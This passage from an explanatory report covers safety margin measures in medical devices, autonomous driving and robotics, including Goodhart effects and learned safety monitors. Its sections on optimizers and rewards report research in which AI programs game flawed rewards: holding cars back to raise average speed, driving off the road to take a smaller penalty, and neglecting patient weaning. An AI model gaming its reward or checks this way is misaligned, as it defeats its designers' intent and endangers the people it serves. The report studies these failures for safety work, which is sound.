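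Saturation was in range 85% of the time with the device and 63% with manual care. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 21 percentage points, or about five hours a day. Most of the gain came from avoiding too much oxygen. Time above 96% fell by 18 points, while time below 88% fell by only 1.3 points, or about 19 minutes a day.

### Two sensors, two results

Every patient wore two oximeters, usually on opposite hands. *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults*, a slide deck by the trial's first author, Douin, identifies one as the device's own Nonin sensor and the other as the hospital's, made by Masimo or Medtronic. The gain was 28 percentage points on the device's sensor and 14 on the hospital's. The 21-point figure combines the two.

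Some gap between the measured and true oxygen saturation is inevitable because the controller acts on its sensor's reading, including any error in it. If the sensor reads 2 points too high, a device that holds the reading at 93% holds the true saturation at 91%.

Suppose each sensor has a normally distributed error that varies between patients, independently of the other sensor's error, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The device holds its own reading at exactly 93%, so its sensor shows every patient in range. This overstates how well the device works, because the true saturation is in range for about 87% of patients. The second sensor adds its own error and shows only 71% in range, which understates how well the device works.

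The hospital sensor may also have been biased towards manual care, since it was connected to the hospital's monitoring system and staff presumably used it to adjust the oxygen. A gain of 14 points on that sensor (confidence interval 9 to 18) is therefore good evidence that the device controls oxygen better than staff do. The true gain is probably between 14 and 28 points.

The gap can't show which sensor was more accurate, because the trial did not compare either with arterial blood. It also can't reveal an error that both sensors share, such as reading too high in patients with dark skin. The gain was similar across skin tones, but it was measured only by the oximeters. A controller that acts on falsely high readings would give these patients too little oxygen for as long as it ran.

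### The effect on patients

The trial found no clear benefit to patients. Of the 152 patients with the device, 14 later needed stronger breathing support, compared with 11 of the 148 under manual care. Four patients with the device and five without it died in hospital. Patients came off oxygen after a median of 1.05 days with the device and 1.15 days without it. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm.

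Critical Care Reviews also cites three trials in which giving ventilated patients less oxygen did not reduce deaths. If the same is true on ordinary wards, most of the extra time in range may matter little to patients.

The device could still be useful if it saved staff time. A heading in the university's press release, *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (Kelley, 2026), says the device reduces workload. The text only partly supports this, since staff made fewer manual adjustments but the researchers have not yet studied workload. The device was not cleared for sale in the United States at the time of the trial.

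In one sleeping patient, a poor oximeter signal led the device to raise the flow to its maximum of 15 litres per minute, and the patient then had a nosebleed. On an ordinary monitor, a false low reading causes a false alarm, but this device responded by giving more oxygen. If more oxygen doesn't change a faulty reading, a controller keeps increasing the flow until it reaches a limit. The result could be much worse than a nosebleed for the patients with chronic lung disease who have their own oxygen scale in NEWS2.

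The trial's organizers then required humidified oxygen for flows above 8 litres per minute. Humidification makes high flow less irritating but doesn't stop a bad signal from causing it. A more direct safeguard would be for the device to stop increasing the flow and call a nurse after several increases in a row fail to raise the saturation. Either the sensor is wrong or the patient is getting worse, and both need a person's attention.

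A working controller can hide a patient's decline, as the body's own compensation can. Suppose a patient's lungs are failing and the device raises the oxygen flow from 2 to 12 litres per minute to hold saturation at 93%. On the NEWS2 chart, 93% scores 2 points and extra oxygen scores another 2, whatever the flow, so the oxygen part of the score stays at 4. Staff therefore need a flow alarm that sounds where they can hear it. The device in the trial sounded alarms only in the patient's room.

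### Testing a controller

Evaluators should measure a controller's performance with a sensor it does not use. In a comparison with manual control, that sensor should be one that staff don't use either. For oxygen, this means taking arterial blood samples from some patients in both groups, at times chosen in advance, and reporting the results by skin tone. Before any patient uses the device, engineers should feed it a false low reading, a frozen reading and a missing one, and record what it does to the oxygen flow.

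These tests show only whether the controller controls the right number. Testing whether that helps patients means measuring outcomes, which usually requires a much larger trial. A trial would need about 1,200 patients, four times as many as SAVE-O2 AI had, to detect a halving of the 7% rate of respiratory failure under manual care. It would need about 14,000 to detect a fall in deaths from 3.4% to 2.6%, the rates in the two groups.

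## Giving the measure to an optimizer

The device in the SAVE-O2 AI trial could adjust only the oxygen flow. But a planner or learning program may compare thousands of options and keep the one that scores best. Choosing options this way can make a margin measure less reliable even if nobody changes its formula, sensor or threshold.

### Why search makes a measure less reliable

When more safety means less speed or more expense, the best option a threshold permits usually lies on the threshold. Suppose the designer of the robot arm in the earlier example underestimated a worker's reach by 0.1 metres, so the arm needs 1.19 metres of separation instead of the specified 1.09. If people program the arm's paths by hand and the closest approaches range evenly from 1.09 to 2.09 metres, 10% of the paths come too close. With the same error, a planner that minimizes travel time makes the closest approach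 exactly 1.09 metres on every path, so all of them come too close.

Searching over many plans also favours measurement errors that make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose a plan would bring a robot to 0.5 metres from a person, and a safety test requires a measured clearance of at least 1 metre. The measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The plan passes only if the error is +0.5 metres or more, which happens 4.8% of the time. If a planner tries 100 such plans, each with an independent error, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.952¹⁰⁰, or 99%.

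The problem gets worse when the dangerous plans are also the attractive ones. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans are fast and leave 0.5 metres, and the other 10 are slow and leave 1.5 metres. On average, about four of the fast plans and nine or ten of the slow ones pass the test. Picking a passing plan at random would give a dangerous one about 31% of the time, while a planner that picks the fastest passing plan gets a dangerous one 99% of the time.

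These figures assume the errors are independent. If the software misjudged every plan's clearance by the same amount, trying more plans would not raise the 4.8%. Similar plans usually share part of their error, so most real cases probably fall between these two extremes.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal.

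| Kind | What happens | Example with a margin measure |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | A plan with 0.5 metres of clearance passes a 1-metre test |
| Extremal | Search reaches situations where the proxy no longer follows the goal | Two cars travel 2 metres apart at equal speed, with an infinite TTC |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy without changing what causes the harm | Drugs suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and more patients die |
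| Adversarial | People with goals of their own act on the proxy | Hospitals choose a treatment partly because it moves a patient up a waiting list |

Regressional effects occur with any imperfect measure, but they can be mild. Suppose a planner picks the plan with the largest measured clearance. True clearances vary between plans with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the chosen plan measures 1 metre above average, its expected true clearance is only 0.64 metres above average (0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3²)), which is still safer than most plans.

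Whether this continues as the search grows depends on how often very large errors occur, assuming the measured value is the true value plus an independent error. If very large errors are extremely rare, as with a normal distribution, selecting for ever higher scores keeps improving the true value. But if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are not that rare, and that tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the improvement eventually disappears. The highest scores then come almost entirely from errors, and the chosen plan is on average no better than one picked at random.

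Suppose no plan has a true clearance above 5 metres, but for one plan in 1,000 the software misses an obstacle and reports 50 metres. If an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans, there is a 1% chance that it picks one with this error. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 the optimizer is almost certain to pick one. Someone who tested the software on a few dozen plans would probably never see the error.

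The main objection to this result is that real errors are rarely independent of the situation. TTC is most misleading when two cars are close together at equal speed, and a planner that gains by driving close behind others will put its car in that situation. If errors were independent, the worst outcome would be a plan of average safety, but a planner that tailgates does worse than average.

The reassuring half of the result can also fail when the error depends on how good the plan is. Suppose the error is normally distributed with a large spread for ordinary plans, and zero for exceptional ones. The highest scores then come from ordinary plans with large errors in their favor, even though the measure is perfect for the plans that matter most. The result is therefore more useful as a warning than as a safety argument. It is a reason to check how large a measure's worst errors are, and where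 they occur, before using it as a target.

### Gaming in driving simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained programs of different sizes on deliberately flawed rewards. In one simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The intended goal was short journeys, but the reward was based on average speed. More capable programs learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that motorway traffic kept moving fast.

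Keeping a few cars waiting can produce a higher average speed than letting them in. If 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second while 2 wait, the average speed is 27.3. If letting the 2 cars in slows everyone to 25, the average is 25. The waiting cars lower the average only slightly, however long they wait.

In the same study's blood-glucose simulation, the reward was a health-risk score based on blood sugar, but the intended goal was a low cost to the patient. Training improved the score but increased that cost. Neither case exactly matches a margin measure, since average speed is not a distance to danger, and whether cost should outweigh health risk is debatable. But the study showed that a reward that works for a weak optimizer can fail for a stronger one.

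Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found a more recent example by accident. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, they trained a simulated car to overtake and to turn at junctions without traffic lights. They tried the common practice of penalizing collisions more than other unsafe events. Instead of learning to avoid collisions, the car learned to drive off the road and take the lower penalty. They do not report how often this happened, but they found it particularly severe when avoiding a crash took a series of actions.

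That last detail suggests how the exploit arises. Suppose the car loses 10 points for a collision and 5 for leaving the road. A car early in training that avoids only 30% of collisions can expect to lose 7 points by staying on the road, so it does better by leaving. Staying on the road scores better only once the car can avoid more than half of collisions, and a car that always leaves never gets the practice it needs to reach that level.

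Li and colleagues settled on a penalty of 10 for every unsafe event. A uniform penalty reflects harm less accurately, because running onto a verge is usually not as bad as a head-on crash. It worked better because the agent could no longer get a smaller penalty by choosing a less serious unsafe event. A scale that ranks harms correctly can therefore still be a poor reward.

They also tried TTC as a cost. The car learned faster at first but eventually drove worse than with the plain cost. They suspect that such measures cover only certain types of conflict and so discourage the program from exploring other solutions. TTC failed as a reward here, but they don't describe the failure as gaming.

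### Crashes that reveal little about the car under test

Engineers also use optimizers to look for weaknesses in self-driving software. A program controls another vehicle in a simulation and earns a reward for getting close to the car under test or hitting it. The easiest way to earn the reward is to drive badly, for example by swerving into the car's path when it has no room to brake. The test then records a crash that no driver in that car could have prevented.

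Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, tried to separate such crashes from real failures. Their program rejects a crash if the other vehicle cut in or braked at less than a safe distance, or accelerated into the car from behind. It gives a 30-point bonus for a valid crash and a penalty for one that breaks the distance rule.

They compared this with an earlier method that rewards every crash equally. The earlier method found fewer valid failures than a search through fixed sequences of manoeuvres, even though its vehicle, unlike the fixed sequences, could react to the car under test. Humeniuk and colleagues think this is probably because its reward doesn't favour valid crashes. Training with the validity rules found more valid failures than either, and searching over starting positions and speeds as well raised the number by up to another 70%. The roughly 200 distinct failures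 for each car fell into about 12 patterns, few enough for engineers to fix.

The rules themselves contain a margin measure with hand-set values. The safe distance assumes that both vehicles can brake at 5 m/s², that the car under test reacts in 0.2 seconds, and that 5 metres should remain. When both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 metres, or 0.4 seconds of headway. A vehicle could cut in 10 metres ahead, brake hard and still count as fair. A longer assumed reaction time would reclassify some valid failures as unfair, so readers should check these values before relying on a count of valid failures.

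### Time-to-collision in planner benchmarks

Many research teams now compare driving planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Its first version calculates a score for each scene, which *PlanWAM* (2026) gives as

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort. According to *Centaur* (2025), the TTC term checks whether the car would hit something within 1 second if it continued at constant velocity from any point on its path.

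NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a planner that scores zero on either can't make up for it by driving faster. But TTC is part of an average, so a planner can offset a lower TTC score with more progress. Because TTC and progress have equal weight, raising average progress by 10 percentage points offsets failing the TTC check in up to an additional 10% of scenes, provided the other terms stay the same. A projected collision 1.05 seconds away also gets full marks on the check, so leaving more room than that doesn't raise the TTC score.

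The second version may leave another gap. If the human driver's own path scored zero on a component, the benchmark gives every planner full marks for it. That is fair when the scene makes the check impossible to pass, but it also lets a planner come arbitrarily close to danger in those scenes without losing marks on that component.

NAVSIM's first version also replays recorded traffic for four seconds, so other cars never react to the planner, as *S2Planner* (2026) explains. A planner could cut in on another driver without the simulation showing whether that driver would have had to brake hard. A planner could clearly game the TTC term this way, but there seems to be no documented case of one doing so.

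Some teams train on the same score that they report. *FlowR2A* (2026), for example, uses the NAVSIM score both to construct rewards and to evaluate the result. Readers then can't tell from a higher score whether the planner drives better or has only become better at scoring.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner that chose between options using a distance-based collision criterion and no TTC term. In the harder stage of NAVSIM's second version, where other traffic reacts, its collision score rose from 79.9 to 90.3, its TTC score from 76.1 to 87.7, and its score for staying on the drivable area from 75.6 to 79.1. This suggests real improvement, because a planner exploiting a quirk of the collision criterion would probably not have improved on the other two measures. The drivable-area result is the better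 evidence, because TTC and collisions have much in common.

### Vital signs as rewards

Researchers have begun to train programs that recommend treatment, often with a reward built from physiological bands. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, used records from 379 patients with a pump supporting a failing heart. The program chooses one of eight pump levels. The goal is to wean the patient by lowering the level while the patient remains stable.

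The reward subtracts penalties for abnormal readings. For heart rate, the penalty is

max(0, (heart rate − 75)² / 250 − 1)

The heart-rate penalty is zero from 59.2 to 90.8 beats per minute and rises steeply outside that band, reaching 7.1 at 120. The formula uses the lowest of the six readings in each hour. An hour with five readings of 120 and one of 90 therefore gets no penalty, while a steady 120 gets 7.1. Using the lowest reading makes sense for blood pressure, where low values are the main danger, but for heart rate it misses most fast episodes.

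The reward also leaves out the pump level, so a program can score well without weaning patients off the pump. Tumay and colleagues point out that the method with the best stability reward in simulation largely neglected weaning, which they noticed because they also calculated a separate weaning score. The program was following its reward as written, so this was a failure of the reward as a target, though observed only in a simulated patient.

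The weaning score counts a patient as stable if blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength have changed little over the past hour, so a patient with steady but dangerously low blood pressure would qualify. A program trained on this score alone could therefore earn points by withdrawing support from someone who needs it, though nobody has reported this happening.

The best defence of physiological rewards is that a program learns very little from deaths. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDR* that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. Their sepsis data covered 7,501 patients for up to 72 hours each, so hourly readings can give up to 540,000 signals, while a reward based on deaths gives only one per patient.

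In the sepsis task, programs trained on deaths alone matched the treatment that surviving patients had received 25.4% of the time, and programs trained on physiology matched it 27.5% of the time, a small difference. The estimated value of the treatment was much lower for the programs trained on deaths (−45.3 against −13.1, where higher is better). However, that estimate used a reward function written by a language model, which probably also scores physiology. If so, programs trained on physiology should do well on it whether or not they save more lives.

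Having 540,000 readings also doesn't help if they are the wrong target. In the trial of drugs for extra heartbeats, a program rewarded for suppressing those beats would have had plenty of feedback, nearly all of it positive. Xu and colleagues check their rewards against survival, and in the sepsis task they found a correlation of 0.68 with a score that combines survival and stable organ function. But this correlation comes from patients whom doctors treated in the usual way, and a program that treats patients differently to raise the reward can break it.

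Xu and colleagues warn that a simple band, such as a reward of +1 whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80, is likely to encourage drugs that raise the pressure directly. They also infer from their evaluation that programs trained on a mixture of deaths and physiology can score well by keeping a patient "in a safe but non-improving state". The evaluation used past records, and no program treated anyone.

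Awarding one point for every hour in the band creates an incentive to delay recovery. Holding a patient there on heavy drugs for 48 hours earns 48 points, while getting the patient well enough to leave after 20 hours earns 20. The proposed alternative rewards improvement by giving points once, when a patient enters the band, and subtracts points for each treatment. This removes the incentive to delay recovery, but it still relies on somebody having chosen the right readings.

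Training on physiology and using deaths for the final judgement seems a reasonable compromise, but that judgement has to come from new patients. Zhao (2026) stresses in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a good score on historical data is not evidence that a program will improve care. Zhao also recommends varying the reward slightly and treating it as badly specified if the recommended treatment changes a lot. That check needs no patients and would be a good first test of any band.

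### Ranking patients for heart transplants

People can optimize a measure too. In October 2018, the United States replaced its three priority levels for adults waiting for a heart transplant with six, aiming to reach the patients most likely to die soon. The new levels rely heavily on which device is supporting the patient and on haemodynamic criteria (limits on blood pressure and blood flow).

A patient with a balloon pump, a device in the aorta that helps the heart for days or weeks, could qualify for the second-highest level. The patient generally also had to meet criteria for shock, such as a systolic pressure below 90 mm Hg and low output from the heart. Patients treated with heart-strengthening drugs alone usually ranked lower, so a doctor could move some patients up the list by changing their treatment. Here people gain by making a situation look more dangerous, whereas with most of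 the measures described so far they gain by making it look safer.

Device use changed quickly. Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy*, compared patients who joined the list in the five months from December 2018 with those who joined in the same months a year earlier. The share with a balloon pump rose by about 4 percentage points, while the share on low-dose drugs fell by about 18. The share with exception requests, in which a hospital argues that a patient deserves a higher level than the rules give, rose by about 12 points. The share at the second-highest level was about 14 points higher than it would have been for the earlier group under the new rules.

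The change could have several innocent explanations. The new rules were meant to send more hearts to patients on temporary devices, so the share of recipients with such devices would have risen even if doctors had changed nothing. That can't explain the change among patients joining the list, so Parker and colleagues' comparison is more informative than a count of transplants. Hospitals may also have listed very sick patients who previously had little chance of getting a heart in time, which would be a success for the policy.

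Doctors may also have had good medical reasons to switch. If a patient on a temporary device can expect a heart within weeks, waiting in hospital with a balloon pump may be better than having open-heart surgery for a long-term pump. In that case, the rules changed which treatment was best. Treatment of shock was also improving, but that would normally cause a gradual rise rather than a jump from one winter to the next.

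The ranking itself probably changed how doctors treated patients. The figures do not show that doctors fitted devices that patients didn't need, or that anyone reported false readings. A comparison with hospitals that treat the same kind of shock but do no transplants would help, because those hospitals gain nothing from a patient's rank.

The ranking can become less accurate even if every doctor acts in good faith. Before the change, a balloon pump was a sign that a doctor thought drugs were not enough. Afterwards, it could also mean that the doctor wanted the patient to get a heart sooner. The pump carries risks of bleeding, stroke and leg damage, and each patient who moves up the list makes others wait longer. In 2023 the US transplant network approved a rule requiring hospitals to show that drugs had failed or were unsuitable before a patient with a pump could qualify for the second-highest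 level. This restores some of the information that the pump alone used to give.

### Remedies and their limits

A wider margin is the simplest remedy. The table gives the threshold at which there is a 1% chance that at least one of the plans with 0.5 metres of true clearance passes. The last column gives the chance that a safe plan with 1.5 metres of clearance passes at the same threshold.

| Dangerous plans tried | Threshold needed | Chance that a given safe plan passes |
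|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 m | 84% |
| 100 | 1.62 m | 35% |
| 10,000 | 1.93 m | 8% |

The threshold grows slowly, but the test soon rejects most of the safe plans, and the robot may freeze. The calculation also assumes that errors are normally distributed. If the software completely overlooks an obstacle in one plan in 1,000, no threshold helps, and among 10,000 dangerous plans at least one is almost certain to pass.

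Another remedy is to make safety a hard limit instead of a penalty, so that the program removes forbidden options before comparing the rest. If the penalty for crossing a line is 100 points, an optimizer will choose a plan that crosses it 1% of the time whenever the plan gains more than 1 point elsewhere. For this reason, Zhao recommends against representing absolute medical exclusions only as large penalties.

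However, a program that receives a limit doesn't necessarily meet it. Li and colleagues set a cost limit of 0.01 per run, which at 10 points per unsafe event allows about one such event in 1,000 runs. In the overtaking test, their method still had 99 collisions and 4 departures from the road in 2,000 runs, or about 50 per 1,000. They attribute the poor results in this test partly to other vehicles in the simulator that change lanes instantly. An average can also stay within its limit despite a rare but severe violation. Even a limit that the program always respects applies only to the measured value, and errors in that value still matter most at the threshold.

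Held-out measures, which engineers keep from the optimizer, deal with selected errors more directly. Suppose one of the 100 dangerous plans has passed the first test by luck. If engineers measure its clearance again with an independent method of the same accuracy, it has only a 4.8% chance of passing the second test. But if they send each failure back and let the planner try again, the chance that a dangerous plan gets through reaches 62% after 20 rounds. The second measure has then become part of the target, so engineers should limit and record its use.

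A held-out measure should also cover something the first measure leaves out. In the overtaking test, an earlier method had 97 collisions, almost the same as the 99 for Li and colleagues' method. But the earlier method failed to reach its goal in time in 887 of the 2,000 runs, compared with none for Li and colleagues' method.

The remaining option is to reduce the search by trying fewer plans, stopping training earlier or keeping the program close to behaviour that people have already tested. Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) took the last approach in *POPCORN*, for patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Their program could recommend a treatment only if doctors had been reasonably likely to choose it in a similar situation, which ruled out rare and unknown actions.

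Tumay and colleagues use a softer version that subtracts points when a simulated situation and pump level are unlike anything in their records. In two of the five variants, the penalty stayed at zero throughout training. In their best variant for patient stability, it could subtract at most 0.2 points from a reward that ranged from −2 to 2, a loss the program could easily offset elsewhere. Anyone who relies on such a penalty should check how often it applies and whether it is large enough to change the program's decisions.

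Staying close to past practice also preserves its mistakes. A program limited to what doctors commonly did in the 1980s could still have prescribed the harmful drugs for extra heartbeats.

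## When no distance to the hazard can be written down

An optimizer can exploit a poor margin measure, but some hazards have no usable measure at all. For these hazards, every gap a car or robot can measure stays wide until it is too late to act.

Suppose a car passes a stopped school bus at 10 metres per second, leaving a two-metre gap at the side. Nothing in view is heading for the car's path, so its time to collision (TTC) is infinite. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 8.25 metres to stop. If a child runs out from in front of the bus when the car is 5 metres away, the TTC drops from infinity to half a second, and the car cannot stop in time.

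If a designer covered this case by assuming that a child stands at every spot the sensors can't see, the car would have to crawl past every parked van, because the distance to a hidden spot shrinks to almost nothing as the car draws level with it. Traffic law uses a signal instead of a distance. In Texas, for example, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus displays its stop signals.

Children hidden from view are a hazard for driverless cars. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

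### Cars that passed stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. It then drove along the whole left side of the bus, past the extended stop arm. At one point it turned right to avoid hitting the bus's front corner, so it was still avoiding collisions with objects it detected.

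Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing for 3,067 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

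The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to the filing, the collision-avoidance sensors and software remained fully functional as the cars drove past. That is somewhat reassuring, because the cars would probably have braked for a child in plain view. But drivers have to wait for a school bus largely to protect children they can't see.

Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most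 of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin, so human drivers don't set a high standard here. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people make this mistake. The comparison helps in judging how dangerous the fault is, but not in finding it. To find it, engineers could park a bus on a test track before each release, leave its stop arm out for several minutes, feed the car a false prediction that it is blocking the bus, and check that the car stays where it is.

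### Closed freeway lanes

A closed lane creates a similar problem. An empty lane behind a row of cones scores well on every measure of distance to other vehicles, and the space between two cones looks like any other gap a car can fit through. The danger comes from workers and machines that may be further along the lane.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to software that wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

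If the priorities were at fault, a working margin measure may have made things worse. A planner that steers away from nearby traffic is more likely to move into an empty lane, unless something else in the software marks that lane as forbidden. The filing doesn't describe the planner in enough detail to confirm this.

Waymo's update gave construction zones priority over other freeway hazards, improved how the cars recognize them, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November.

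Three of Waymo's cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Separately, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November and told KQED that the repeated entries posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company also filed a new recall and was still working on a remedy.

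Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents, which is good news but weak evidence of safety. Even if 24% of such entries ended in a collision, 11 in a row would avoid one about 5% of the time. The entries also don't affect Waymo's injury rate until somebody gets hurt, so the company's low crash rate is consistent with the regulator's ban.

Floods are another example. Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because on faster roads they might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A car can measure the distance to the edge of the water, but whether it can get through depends mostly on the depth.

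### A full cup above a laptop

Robots that work in homes face many hazards of this kind. Suppose an arm carries a full cup of water half a metre above an open laptop. A small tilt could destroy the laptop, even though the arm is not about to touch anything.

Once somebody has thought of this hazard, it is easy to write a formula for the margin, such as the horizontal distance between the cup and the edge of the laptop. Thinking of every such hazard is harder. With 50 kinds of household object, there are 2,450 ways to hold one kind above another, and whether one of these is dangerous can depend on whether a cup is full or a laptop is open. Researchers call this semantic safety because it depends on what the objects are as well as where they are.

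*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to list what the robot should avoid. The robot uses its cameras to build a three-dimensional map of labeled objects. The language model then lists unsafe arrangements, such as a cup of water above a laptop, and unsafe movements, such as tilting a full cup. Software turns these into geometric limits and enforces them together with the ordinary collision limits. The team demonstrated the system in a real kitchen, both with a person steering the arm and with a learned controller.

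A person can still read the list and correct it, which is much of what makes hand-written measures useful. But if the map labels the laptop as a tray, the limit never applies.

It also depends on how well the model judges danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a test built from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes that the team altered to make them hazardous. With the best set of written rules, the model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time. At that rate, a robot that made 300 such judgements a day would get about 47 wrong. Everyday scenes are probably easier than the test, and models have improved a lot since early 2025, but the error rate would have to fall a long way. A later version of the benchmark, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), adds videos in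 which a scene turns from safe to unsafe, which is closer to what a robot faces.

### Learning the margin from images

Some failures are hard to describe even as a relation between labelled objects. Whether sweets fall out of an open bag depends on how the bag folds, where the sweets are inside it and how fast the arm moves. But people can easily see from a picture that sweets have spilled, and Nakamura and colleagues build a margin from that judgement.

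They began by recording 1,300 runs with a robot arm and a bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without spilling any in 150, and spilled Skittles in the other 150. People then labelled the images that showed a failure.

Next, they trained a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow an action. It turns the views from two cameras into 98,304 numbers, together called a latent state. It then predicts the next latent state from the last three and the robot's actions.

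A classifier then gives each latent state z a number ℓ(z), which is the learned margin. Training adds up a loss over the labelled images:

- for a safe image, max(0, δ − ℓ(z))
- for a failed image, max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

Here δ is a positive constant. If δ is 0.1, a safe image with a margin of 0.02 adds a loss of 0.08, while one with a margin of 0.1 or 5 adds nothing. Training therefore fixes the sign of the margin but leaves its size almost unconstrained, whereas a designer chooses the size in a hand-written measure.

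The classifier detects a spill only once it is visible. To find the states from which a spill is already unavoidable, the team calculated the value function V, using ℓ as the margin and the world model in place of a formula for how things move. Calculating V exactly is infeasible with so many numbers, so a reinforcement learning program approximates it by trying out actions inside the world model.

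When the robot is working, the system predicts the result of each proposed action 15 times a second. If V for the predicted state is above 0.3, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the action the program has learned is safest.

In one recorded run of a simulated task, V gave earlier warning of failure than the classifier. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over, although it could touch and tilt them. V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks had only begun to tip. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they were lying on the table.

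### How well the learned monitor worked

The cleanest test used the simulated car that must stay out of a half-metre circle, because a computer can calculate the true V for this car. Nakamura and colleagues compared a monitor given only images and the car's heading with one given the car's exact position. They report an F1 score for each, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The percentages below come from their counts of correct and incorrect classifications.

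| | Exact position | Images |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Doomed states classified as safe (misses) | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Safe states classified as doomed (false alarms) | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Avoidable crashes that the safety policy avoided | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The monitor that used images had a slightly lower F1 score but missed far fewer doomed states. The published scores are calculated with "safe" as the class to detect, and safe states made up 78% of the total. With "doomed" as the class to detect, the scores fall to 0.957 and 0.948. Readers of an F1 score for a safety monitor need to know which class it refers to and what share of doomed states the monitor missed.

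A policy can also detect danger and still fail to escape it. A perfect controller could have avoided the circle from all 250 starting points in the last row, but the safety policy that used images crashed from 10 of them.

In the block task, the unfiltered robot knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs, and the filter reduced this to 20%. An older method that estimates the risk of each action did worse and was very sensitive to its threshold. Halving the permitted risk from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced runs with a fallen block only from 28% to 22%, but raised runs in which the robot never finished the task from 4% to 70%.

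For the sweets, the team deliberately trained a bad controller on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of them. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single sweet in three of them and 24% of the sweets in the other.

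A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the filter probably works, but 15 runs are too few to show how well. The comparison also counted only runs in which the robot grasped the bag, so it would not penalize a filter that prevented spills by preventing grasps. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

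On their project website, Nakamura and colleagues show that the filter sometimes lets one or two sweets fall out because the cameras can't see where the sweets are inside the bag. The spills are worse when neither camera can see the open end. As with the child behind the bus, a margin learned from images can't respond to something the images don't show. A useful test would be to cover the opening in recorded images and check whether V falls. If V stays high, the monitor is treating a lack of evidence as safety.

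### Three repairs

Later papers, mostly from the same research group, each deal with one weakness of this method.

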